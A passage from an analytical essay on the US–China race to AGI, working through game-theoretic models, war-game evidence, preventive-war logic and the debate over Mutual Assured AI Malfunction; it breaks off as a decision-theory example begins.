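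### When racing pays whatever the rival does

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models a race in which two states each make one choice, whether to develop AI cautiously or fast. Exactly one will reach AGI first. The winner gets A and the loser gets B, which is smaller but still positive because the loser can also use AGI once it exists. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A cautious state facing a fast one wins with probability x, which is less than 0.5. If either state chooses fast development, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

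If the rival is cautious, racing raises a state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. This adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to the state's expected payoff, but racing also subtracts c. If the rival races, staying cautious lowers the state's chance of winning from 0.5 to x, so racing is again worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). In this case racing subtracts nothing more, because the rival's decision has already imposed c on both states.

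Racing is therefore always the best reply to a racing rival. It is also the best reply to a cautious one if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When this holds, racing is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other side does.

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. The gain from racing is then 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table shows what a state can expect for two values of c.

| Situation | c = 10 | c = 20 |
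|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival is cautious | 66 | 56 |
| Both are cautious | 60 | 60 |
| Both race | 50 | 40 |
| It is cautious and its rival races | 34 | 24 |

When c is 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. Racing gets a state 66 instead of 60 if the other holds back, and 50 instead of 34 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 50, although both would have got 60 if neither had raced.

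When c is 20, a state that races against a cautious rival gets only 56. Mutual caution is now stable, since neither state gains by abandoning it alone. Mutual racing is stable too, because a state that slowed down alone would drop from 40 to 24. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Both states prefer mutual caution, but they have to trust each other enough to choose it.

A state should hold back only if it is more than 80% confident that its rival will be cautious. Compared with holding back, racing leaves it 4 worse off if the rival is cautious and 16 better off if the rival races, and these balance when the chance of a cautious rival is 80%. If A − B were 40 instead of 80, the state would need only 40% confidence. A state that believes the prize is bigger therefore needs more confidence in its rival before it holds back, even where restraint is still stable.

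The temptation to race depends on how much haste affects who wins, as well as on the size of the prize. If haste made little difference, so that x were 0.45, the gain from racing would fall from 16 to 4, and neither value of c would produce a prisoner's dilemma. Quick followers also weaken the temptation by raising B, and difficulty with conversion weakens it by lowering A. A government convinced of a decisive advantage expects B to be low and A to be high.

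*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result with a model in which the cautious option is not to build superintelligence at all. Racing is the dominant strategy only if the probability of catastrophe is below W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%. Above it, the race is a stag hunt, a coordination game in which each side does best to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Two heads of Western AI companies, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, so by their own estimates the game may already be a stag hunt.

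The harm of losing does not appear in that formula, because nobody loses if both sides pause. In the RAND model, somebody still wins when both sides are cautious, so fear of coming second affects their choices. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a moratorium, notes that other researchers also consider the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A small change in c or A − B can turn one game into the other, so the label matters less than these values.

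### When AGI could arrive in any round

Governments can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two states play repeated rounds until one builds AGI. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, in which case both states collect a return on the AI they have so far and play again. If both states are cautious, each earns C per round, and a state that races alone earns F.

Suppose first that each state chooses one policy and sticks to it until AGI arrives. Mutual caution is stable if

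((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

In the example with c = 10, racing alone brings a net gain of 16 − 10 = 6 if AGI arrives. With a 10% chance of AGI in each round, the left side is 0.67, so caution is stable if it earns over 0.67 more per round than racing alone. With a 50% chance, it has to earn over 6 more. A government that thinks AGI is close therefore has a stronger reason to race, even if it expects the same prize.

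The formula favors caution only if caution earns more than racing in the meantime. It might, if rushed products caused accidents and drove customers away. But if racing earns more, as investors in AI presumably expect, its right side is negative. Mutual caution then fails in every prisoner's dilemma, and a long wait makes it harder to sustain in a coordination game.

States can also react to each other. Under a "grim trigger", both are cautious until one of them races, after which both race for good. If the returns per round are the same whatever the states do, the condition for cooperation reduces to

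c > (1 − p) × (0.5 − x)(A − B).

A state that stops cooperating improves its odds for only one round, and it starts a race whose losses it will share. With a gain of 16 and a loss of 10, cooperation holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below 62.5%. With the same numbers, the states faced a prisoner's dilemma when they played only once.

This hopeful result assumes that the rival notices the breach within a round, and that the odds return to even once both states race, as if the cheat had gained no head start. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion would reject the second assumption. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) finds that repeating the game makes competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. But Root's starting game lets the two states sabotage each other,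 so the models are not directly comparable. When Root adds risks that accumulate over time, some cooperation becomes possible.

### One believer can be enough

Abraham and colleagues assume that both states see the same risks and rewards, and they list differing perceptions as a topic for future work. The following example uses invented numbers to show what could happen when states disagree.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100 more than coming second if the advantage is decisive, and 10 more if it is not. A state gives the decisive case a probability of q, so it expects a difference of

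100q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 90q.

With x at 0.3, racing is worth 0.2 × (10 + 90q) = 2 + 18q. If c is 10, racing is dominant when q is above about 0.44, because 2 + 18q is then more than 10. A government could therefore think a decisive advantage is less likely than not and still race whatever its rival did.

The threshold is sensitive to the cost, c. If c is 5, the threshold falls to about 17%. If c is 20, racing is not dominant even for a state that is certain of a decisive advantage. Since c is an expected cost, a value of 10 might represent a 10% chance of losing 100 or a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Two governments that agree about the prize could still disagree about racing because one thinks the danger is greater.

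Now suppose the two states have different beliefs, with c at 10 again. The believer sets q at 0.6 and the sceptic sets it at 0.2. For the believer, racing is worth 12.8, which is more than 10, so it races. For the sceptic, racing is worth only 5.6, so it would stay cautious if the believer did. But because the believer is racing, the sceptic loses 10 whatever it does. Compared with mutual caution, the sceptic ends up 15.6 worse off if it stays cautious and 10 worse off if it races. It therefore races too, even though it thinks there is probably no decisive advantage to win.

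A sceptical government may race merely because it suspects that its rival believes the advantage is decisive. With the same numbers, it stays cautious only if it is at least 56% confident that the rival will too. Two sceptical governments could therefore race because each thinks the other believes in a decisive advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a similar possibility in their conclusion, where a state cuts corners because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive. Public statements could matter a good deal. When an American president says that whoever wins AI wins, Chinese officials may doubt the claim and still conclude that the United States will race.

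Once the sceptic joins the race, the odds are even again, and both states are worse off than if neither had raced. The believer races because the game makes both states choose at once. If it moved first and knew that the sceptic would match it in time, it would do better to hold back. A believer might also race if it expected its rival to notice too late, and it has reason to expect this if it thinks AI progress will be very fast.

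### Does a second racer add to the danger?

In Abraham and colleagues' model, the sceptic joins the race because its own racing does no further harm: the harm from racing, c, is the same whether one state races or both do. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer made catastrophe more likely.

Suppose each racer adds 10 to the losses of both sides. The believer still races, since its gain of 12.8 is more than 10. The sceptic would gain 5.6 from racing but lose another 10, so it stays cautious. One believer then produces one racer instead of two. In general, the sceptic joins only if its own racing adds less than 5.6 to its losses.

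Armstrong and colleagues count the danger differently, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in their model. If the same is true of the two states, a sceptic that stays cautious still has a 30% chance of winning and so preventing the disaster. Racing gives up that chance and raises the sceptic's expected loss from 7 to 10. This increase of 3 is less than the gain of 5.6, so the sceptic races. One believer is therefore enough to make both states race in this version too.

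Which version is most realistic depends on the kind of danger. If any laboratory could lose control of its AI, or let terrorists get hold of it, two hurried laboratories are more dangerous than one. If the first superintelligence determines the outcome, good or bad, a second racer adds little danger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the second assumption. In a reply to a reader, the post's author says that if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, and the probability of catastrophe was high enough, pausing would be the best choice whatever the other side did.

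*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which waiting does nothing to reduce the danger. The severity of the possible disaster therefore doesn't change the point at which a state races, because the state faces that disaster either way. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where waiting keeps a state alive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. This contrast depends on the assumption that the first state to build AGI dominates the other completely and need not fear retaliation, which is doubtful if the rival's submarines and missiles would survive.

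Belief in a decisive advantage can encourage racing in two ways. It makes the prize look bigger, and it makes a second racer look harmless, because the loser's carelessness wouldn't matter if only the first AI did. Warnings about a catastrophe may do little to restrain a racer with this belief unless they also give it a reason to think that its own restraint would make the catastrophe less likely.

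### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu and colleagues kept much of the model from *Racing to the Precipice* but added luck, so that the state with the better score does not always win. The chance that the first state wins is

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety levels, and the e here is the mathematical constant 2.718. The letter m stands for what they call decisiveness. This is a different idea from a decisive advantage: m measures how reliably a small lead wins the race, and enmity measures how much winning matters. If one state's score is 0.1 higher, it wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and 99% when m is 50.

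More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up safety is more likely to change who wins. When the outcome depends mostly on luck, a state gains little by giving up safety. Decisiveness has the same effect as x in the RAND model, since both measure how much rushing improves a state's odds of winning.

Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. If the states find that they are far apart, the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader can be careful, but if they find that they are close, both cut corners on safety. In the limit of a perfectly decisive race, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. With an enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.11, while a lead of 0.9 allows full safety.

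In one simulation, when m is below about 6, states are safer if each knows the other's capability, because weak states stop gambling on a race they are unlikely to win. Above that value, secrecy is safer because it keeps rivals from discovering how close they are. This complicates the usual advice that transparency calms arms races.

The danger also grows when the loser's precautions affect overall safety, as they might if both states ran risky tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues divide a fixed responsibility for safety between the two states, so each one's precautions count for less and each is tempted to leave them to the other. In the earlier calculation, a second source of danger instead kept the sceptic out of the race, because the sceptic could avoid creating a new risk by staying cautious.

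They illustrate the model with four historical cases:

- **Rivals far apart, in secret:** In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four.
- **Rivals close together, in public:** The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. President Eisenhower, who had not been treating the American satellite programme as urgent, now did so, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.
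- **Rivals far apart, in public:** Most countries know that they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up. Argentina and Brazil could build nuclear weapons but have chosen not to.
- **Rivals close together, in secret:** South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990. Because it hid its progress, it did not provoke a race.

These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to illustrate it, so they are not a test. Other explanations are easy to find, since Argentina and Brazil, for instance, were also weighing treaties and trade, not just the size of the gap. The first case is still a useful warning, because the Soviet bluff was meant to discourage the Americans and did the opposite.

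The race to build the atomic bomb became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. They spent heavily, and in 1945 they ran the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown to be very improbable.

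Fear of a German bomb was a large part of the motive for the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail. Yet Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was in sight. A race that begins with belief in a dangerous rival can therefore continue after that belief is corrected, because a large programme may be hard to stop once it is under way.

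Anyone can compare many of the American and Chinese models, and the best of them are only months apart. In this model, a close and public race is the most dangerous kind if small leads decide the result, but the same openness makes the race safer if luck still matters a lot. But companies hold back their strongest models, so part of the race is secret, and a state might easily overestimate what its rival has. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could raise the risk. Surveyed experts at the time thought human-level AI was decades away, and there is much better reason to expect fast progress now. The warning still applies to certainty about who would win and what the winner would get.

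### How people respond when they see a prize

Game theory describes what states would do if they calculated consistently. RAND has also watched people make such decisions in six runs of a role-play exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advise the American president (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American AI company then asks for government support because it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI.

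Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with China.

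This roughly matches the RAND model. Participants who thought A − B was larger leaned towards racing, while those who thought c was larger leaned towards restraint. They also recognised how much depended on judging A − B correctly, and wanted the government to be able to determine quickly whether AGI would give a durable first-mover advantage, though in an actual crisis officials might have to choose before they knew.

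Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) saw similar behaviour in 43 sessions of a different game, Intelligence Rising, in which players explore possible AI futures. They conclude that races are destabilising and that cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. But the rules of any such game reflect its designers' ideas about how AI works. If the rules make racing dangerous, players who race will get into trouble, and that is little evidence about real AI races.

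The Two Moonshots evidence has other weaknesses. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a companion report on a rogue AI scenario. Each two-hour session has 10 to 16 participants, who play officials without having to imitate any past or present officeholder. If the Two Moonshots groups were the same size, the six runs involved between 60 and 96 people. Of the 50 people who played the rogue AI scenario, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and only 17 were current or former government principals or staff. In both scenarios the players advised an American president, so neither exercise shows how Chinese officials would reason.

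Exercises of this size can reveal arguments that planners had overlooked and decisions for which a government has no procedure. They can also show that informed people, given the same facts, recommend opposite policies because they disagree about the first-mover advantage, but not how often real officials would split this way. RAND had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios when Girven, who works on the series, described its aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues likewise plan to look for trends only after running a single scenario enough times.

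The exercises also don't establish that belief in a first-mover advantage caused the aggressive advice. Participants who already distrusted China might have been more likely both to believe in a decisive advantage and to recommend confrontation. RAND could separate these explanations by having briefers tell some groups, chosen at random, that the advantage would last and tell the others that it would soon fade.

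## What would a rival do if it expected to lose?

In the models of the previous section, a state can usually only race or be careful. A state that expects to lose has more options. It could follow close behind, steal the leader's AI models, strengthen its nuclear deterrent, or take preventive action (sabotage, attack or coercion to stop the leader before it becomes too strong). A government considering a sprint has to ask which of these its rival would choose.

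### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premises of the usual case for an American sprint to superintelligence for the sake of argument, and argues that the case defeats itself. The premises are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman think such an advantage would require a very rapid jump in military capability, because rivals could match gradual improvement, and an AI that could defeat nuclear deterrence. They argue that anyone who accepts both premises must also expect three dangers.

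The first danger is war. If the United States were about to gain the power to disarm China, Chinese leaders would have good reason to stop the project while they still could. They might bet that a limited attack with cyber or conventional weapons would not bring nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this risk. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but that contradicts the second premise. The leader might keep the project secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Better security does not solve the problem either, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the leader's models has more reason to attack.

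The second danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat its owner's army, so losing control of it would be as bad as possible. It would also have to improve extremely fast to get ahead of all other advanced AI, which would leave little time to work out how to control it.

The third is concentrated power at home. The few people in charge of such a system would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier. An American sprint meant to protect democracy could therefore end democracy at home. The political scientist James Fearon makes a related point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume of essays from RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. If AI really conferred godlike powers, he writes, racing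 for them would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

The argument works best against people like Aschenbrenner, who accept both premises. It has less force against someone who gives a decisive advantage a 20% chance, since the three dangers become less likely along with the advantage. Katzke and Futerman also say that the United States would have no reason to race if China had not grasped the importance of superintelligence. But a government might race to finish before its rival grasped it, or because it wanted the advantage for its own sake. Their model leaves out the second motive by assuming that states seek only security, though they also quote Amodei's hope for "robust military superiority".

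### If the rival is going to race anyway

Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, which is the coordination game from the previous section. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Racing is better only if p is below 1/9.

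That threshold depends on payoffs that Katzke and Futerman made up. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back before it held back too. People who want to race think winning alone would be worth a great deal, so they would dispute the payoff of 2.

A state that is sure its rival will race should race too, even with the original payoffs, as Katzke and Futerman accept. In another of their examples, the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which American leaders consider as bad as losing control, so the United States goes ahead.

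The second example leaves out war. Suppose that going ahead also brings a chance w of a war as bad as the other two outcomes. The total risk is then

1 − 0.9 × (1 − w),

which is greater than 20% if w is above about 11%. A moderate risk of war would thus be enough to reverse the decision. But if American leaders were 90% sure that China would build superintelligence, going ahead would look better to them unless the risk of war was above 89%.

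The Manhattan Trap gives good reason to think both states would be better off if neither raced, but little reason for one to hold back alone against a determined rival. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states need a way to check on each other, and that even imperfect checks might be enough. Without any checks, a state that expects its rival to win has to consider stopping that rival by force.

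### Why a losing state might attack

War is destructive, so two states should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives several reasons why they sometimes don't, including that a rising state cannot make a believable promise not to use its future strength.

Suppose two states share something that yields 10 a year for ten years. A war would cost each of them 20 and give the winner the whole yield. Today the declining state would have a 60% chance of winning, so a war is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to it and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to the rising state. Both would rather split the yield evenly and get 50 each.

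But in a year the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 10%. It will then be too weak to fight, and the rising state will be able to take everything. Even if the rising state hands over the whole of the first year's yield, the declining state gets only 10 from peace. It gets 40 from war, so it attacks now. The rising state would promise to keep sharing, but nothing could enforce that promise.

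Superintelligence would make the promise even harder to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would not be reassured by American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might eventually help states make binding commitments. Such commitments would remove the problem Fearon describes, but only if they became possible before the shift in power.

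Nuclear weapons weaken the case for attacking. If they raised the expected cost of war in the example from 20 to 80, the declining state would lose 20 by fighting. If its weapons would still protect its share after the shift, it would have no loss to prevent. In his essay for the 2025 volume, Fearon agrees with Winter-Levy that a nuclear power can hold out against a stronger rival if it cares more about the outcome. He expects this to remain true, so he does not think the fear of losing an AI race justifies a preemptive attack or an intensive arms race.

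A state worried about its deterrent could also change its arsenal instead of going to war. Fearon suggests, for example, moving missile submarines into large lakes, where enemy submarine hunters cannot reach them, and hiding nuclear weapons in advance at sea or in the rival's own country. Some of these measures would make accidents or theft more likely. They also take time, which a state might not have during an intelligence explosion.

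### Would China or the United States do it?

Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a frightened government might attack even if Fearon is right about the technology. An attack would happen only if leaders wanted one and deterrence failed. Mueller thinks deterrence usually works when an attack is likely to lead to a major war, and that limited attacks are harder to prevent because their consequences seem less severe and they seem easier to hide.

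Mueller also thinks China might not want to attack at all. It might let the United States pay for the discoveries and then make better use of them, in which case sabotage would cut off its supply of ideas. This fits Chinese policy, which emphasizes adopting AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds that according to most reports on official Chinese thinking, Chinese experts don't expect China to be at a profound disadvantage soon. If those reports are right, China currently lacks the main motive for a preventive attack, although a sudden American breakthrough could give it one.

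Rendall and colleagues add that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and struggle to imagine going to war with a nuclear-armed state over an activity that looks harmless. But the researchers point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war, as a sign of what a government might do to prevent a decisive shift in power. They expect a preventive attack to be much more likely if the rival's AI is visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

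An AI race could also make the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its status is already the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China. A government that would never attack data centres on its rival's territory might take greater risks over Taiwan if it thought the island's chips were deciding the race.

Players of war games have been less restrained. According to Katzke and Futerman, those who were falling behind in Intelligence Rising regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, since players do not face the consequences, but it shows that the idea readily occurs to people in that position.

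### Does doubt make an attack less likely?

Nobody can be sure what a lead in AI is worth, or exactly what a rival is building. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, examines uncertainty about what a rival is building, in the case of states that gain power by investing in weapons. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and there is peace. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion. The paper uses the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as its example. It also finds that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming.

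A calculation with invented numbers shows how doubt about a rival's bid for superintelligence affects the choice between open attack and covert sabotage. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival gained a decisive advantage. It thinks a serious bid has a 50% chance of producing that advantage, and an open attack has an 80% chance of stopping the bid. Attacking a serious bid therefore prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40. If the expected loss from retaliation and escalation is 20, the attack is worthwhile only when the government is more than 50% sure that the bid is serious. Covert sabotage might have only a 40% chance of working, and so prevent an expected loss of 20. But if the sabotage itself carries an expected loss of only 4, it is worthwhile once the government is more than 20% sure.

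If the government becomes more sceptical about AI and cuts its estimate of a decisive advantage from 50% to 25%, both thresholds double. It would then need to be 40% sure before it tried sabotage, and it would never attack openly. Doubt about AI's military value therefore weakens the motive to strike, whereas doubt about what the rival is doing leads to strikes on projects that were never serious bids. Most of these strikes will be low-risk, deniable sabotage.

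Contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues appear to disagree about whether uncertainty makes AI competition more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states know little about each other's capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect uncertainty about how large a lead is and how long it will last to discourage dramatic moves. Both views could be right, because Kreps is mainly concerned with uncertainty about the rival, and Vaynman and Volpe with uncertainty about the value of a lead.

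Uncertainty about whether the first mover gains a decisive advantage also creates dangers. A country that believes its lead matters little may not notice that its rival is terrified of losing. A cautious government would rather wait for better information, but it may strike early if it expects that information to arrive too late to act on.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If rivals could see each other's projects, the threat of preventive action might keep the peace, as in the transparent case that Debs and Monteiro describe. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a similar arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD). A state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by anything from covert interference with training to physical damage, and if every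 state knows this, none should make the attempt.

MAIM is partly a claim that major powers can already spy on and disrupt each other's AI projects and will do so if they feel threatened enough, and partly advice on making this less likely to escalate. The advice is that rivals should talk about which projects would provoke them, agree on a ladder of increasingly severe responses, build data centres away from cities and develop ways to verify what the other side is doing. They should also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that they seem to be preparing a bid for dominance.

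The main red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the most plausible route to dominance and also a plausible way to lose control of AI. Because of that second risk, even a state that doubted AI's military value would have a reason to interfere, as would the leader's own allies.

Under MAIM, unlike MAD, states act before they suffer any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But the United States and China could both retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

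### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, argued in 2025 that the threat behind MAIM is not credible. Their main reason, which Mazarr repeats, is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects depend on a small number of enormous data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with lax security.

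The two sides of the debate over sabotage have different goals in mind. Destroying a country's AI industry would require a huge campaign, but delaying its leading project might not. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that a state can rebuild its data centres or train its models elsewhere. But recent leads have lasted only months, so a six-month delay could put the follower in front. However, a follower that is only months behind has less reason to risk sabotage.

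Wildeford and Delaney's stronger objection is that threats of retaliation could deter the saboteur. In 2018 the American government declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American statements to show that a threat can work without a precise red line, and they note that no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. This example supports their critics at least as much, because a threat that deters attacks on the power grid might also deter attacks on data centres.

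A saboteur could avoid retaliation by hiding its involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works whether or not the victim can identify the attacker, because the risk of sabotage itself deters. Mueller agrees that covert attacks are hard to deter with threats, but adds that attacks small enough to hide may not achieve much. Threatening to respond in kind might not help the victim either, because a state that is losing the race might be happy to give up its own AI project if the leader lost its project too.

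Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined state, since giving up its AI programme would leave it about as badly off as having the programme sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the state down, because it would have to spend heavily on protection. If it also refused to negotiate, its rivals would know that its intentions were hostile and could respond more forcefully. The objection is weaker if the red line is narrow, because a state that avoided only fully automated research would keep its data centres and most of the benefits of AI, and so would have a lot to lose from sabotage.

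### Could anyone see the red line?

A narrow red line is harder to monitor from abroad. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss new algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials because it needed much less computing power than they expected. Progress may also be too fast, or spread across too many laboratories, for spies to follow. And spying to monitor a rival looks the same as spying to steal its secrets, so it could itself raise tensions.

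Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed threats. If the United States saw China collecting advanced chips for a national cloud service, it might mistake the project for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage it. If the United States missed a new method in a Chinese laboratory, China might gain a decisive advantage before anyone reacted.

False alarms can be common even if the spies are good. Suppose one in 20 of the projects they examine is a serious bid for superintelligence, and they recognise 90% of the serious bids but raise a false alarm about 10% of the other projects. Only about 32% of their alarms would then be correct. In the earlier example, this is too low to justify an open attack but high enough to justify covert sabotage. A government that followed those rules would sabotage about two harmless projects for each serious one.

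Hendrycks and Khoja accept that misjudgement is a danger but say it comes from the race and would exist without MAIM. They expect verification to improve and think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take only days or weeks. If he is right, rivals would need an earlier red line, and Hendrycks and Khoja say better transparency would let them set one.

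METR's work at Anthropic suggests that a rival would struggle to tell how much AI was speeding up a competitor's research. Even with inside access, METR's team could only tentatively attribute the company's speed-up to AI, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know much less. The approach to full automation may also be gradual, with people doing a little less of the research each month. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because no single step is alarming enough to justify an attack. Mutual assured destruction has a much clearer trigger, since a missile launch is hard to mistake for routine activity.

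The claim that MAIM adds no danger of its own is also doubtful. States that publicly accept sabotage as a normal response would probably use it more readily. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja think agreed responses would make governments calmer. Nobody has tried such a system, so there is no direct evidence either way.

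### When sabotage pays regardless

Root gives another reason to doubt that MAIM would be stable. In the simplest version of Root's game, the United States and China play once. Their economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two states' economies each grow by 10 if neither interferes with the other. Sabotage reduces the saboteur's growth by 1 and the victim's by 4. A state that cares only about its own growth has no reason to sabotage its rival. But suppose each state considers a unit of growth by its rival half as bad as losing a unit of its own. Sabotage then loses it 1 and gains it the equivalent of 2, whatever the rival does, so both states sabotage each other and each grows by 5 instead of 10. With these numbers, a state benefits from sabotage whenever it gives its rival's growth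 more than a quarter of the weight it gives its own. A state that believes in a decisive advantage gives its rival's growth more weight, because it sees a stronger rival as a threat to its survival.

MAIM requires states to be more selective about whom they sabotage. The threat of sabotage can deter a state from bidding for dominance only if the state expects its rivals to leave it alone when it holds back. In Root's single round, it can't expect that, because rivals also gain from sabotaging a cautious state. A rival therefore also has to make a believable promise not to sabotage states that hold back, which is hard when power is shifting.

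### Vulnerable or resilient?

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each watches the other closely, keeps up in AI and makes its own systems harder to attack. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because it depends on both sides being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAD kept the peace because neither could. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience.

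His proposal rests on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers total dominance. If so, protecting data centres makes sabotage less tempting without threatening anyone very much. If there is an intelligence explosion instead, a losing rival would fear a well-protected project most and might attack before the protection was complete. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja want states to stay vulnerable.

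Mueller notes that a state can't both protect itself as fully as possible and reassure its rival by remaining vulnerable. But some protective measures conflict less with reassurance. Getting better at identifying who is behind a covert attack would deter sabotage without making anyone else less safe. Spare capacity would help a country recover from an attack and give it little new offensive power, though a rival counting on sabotage as its last defence might still object.

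## How should one choose a strategy when the odds are unknown?

A state that races to build advanced AI may provoke its rival into an attack, but a state that holds back may lose to a rival that doesn't. Which danger is greater depends largely on whether the first mover would gain a decisive advantage, and strategists don't agree on the odds of that. Decision theorists have several rules for such choices. Only some require a probability, and different rules can lead to different strategies from the same facts.

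### Three strategies in two worlds

An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. A government has three options. It can sprint to the most advanced AI, putting speed ahead of other goals. It can hedge, staying close to the frontier while also spreading AI through the economy. Or it can focus on adoption and leave the frontier to others. The scores, out of 100, show how well each option turns out for the country if the first mover gains a decisive advantage (the decisive world) and if it doesn't.

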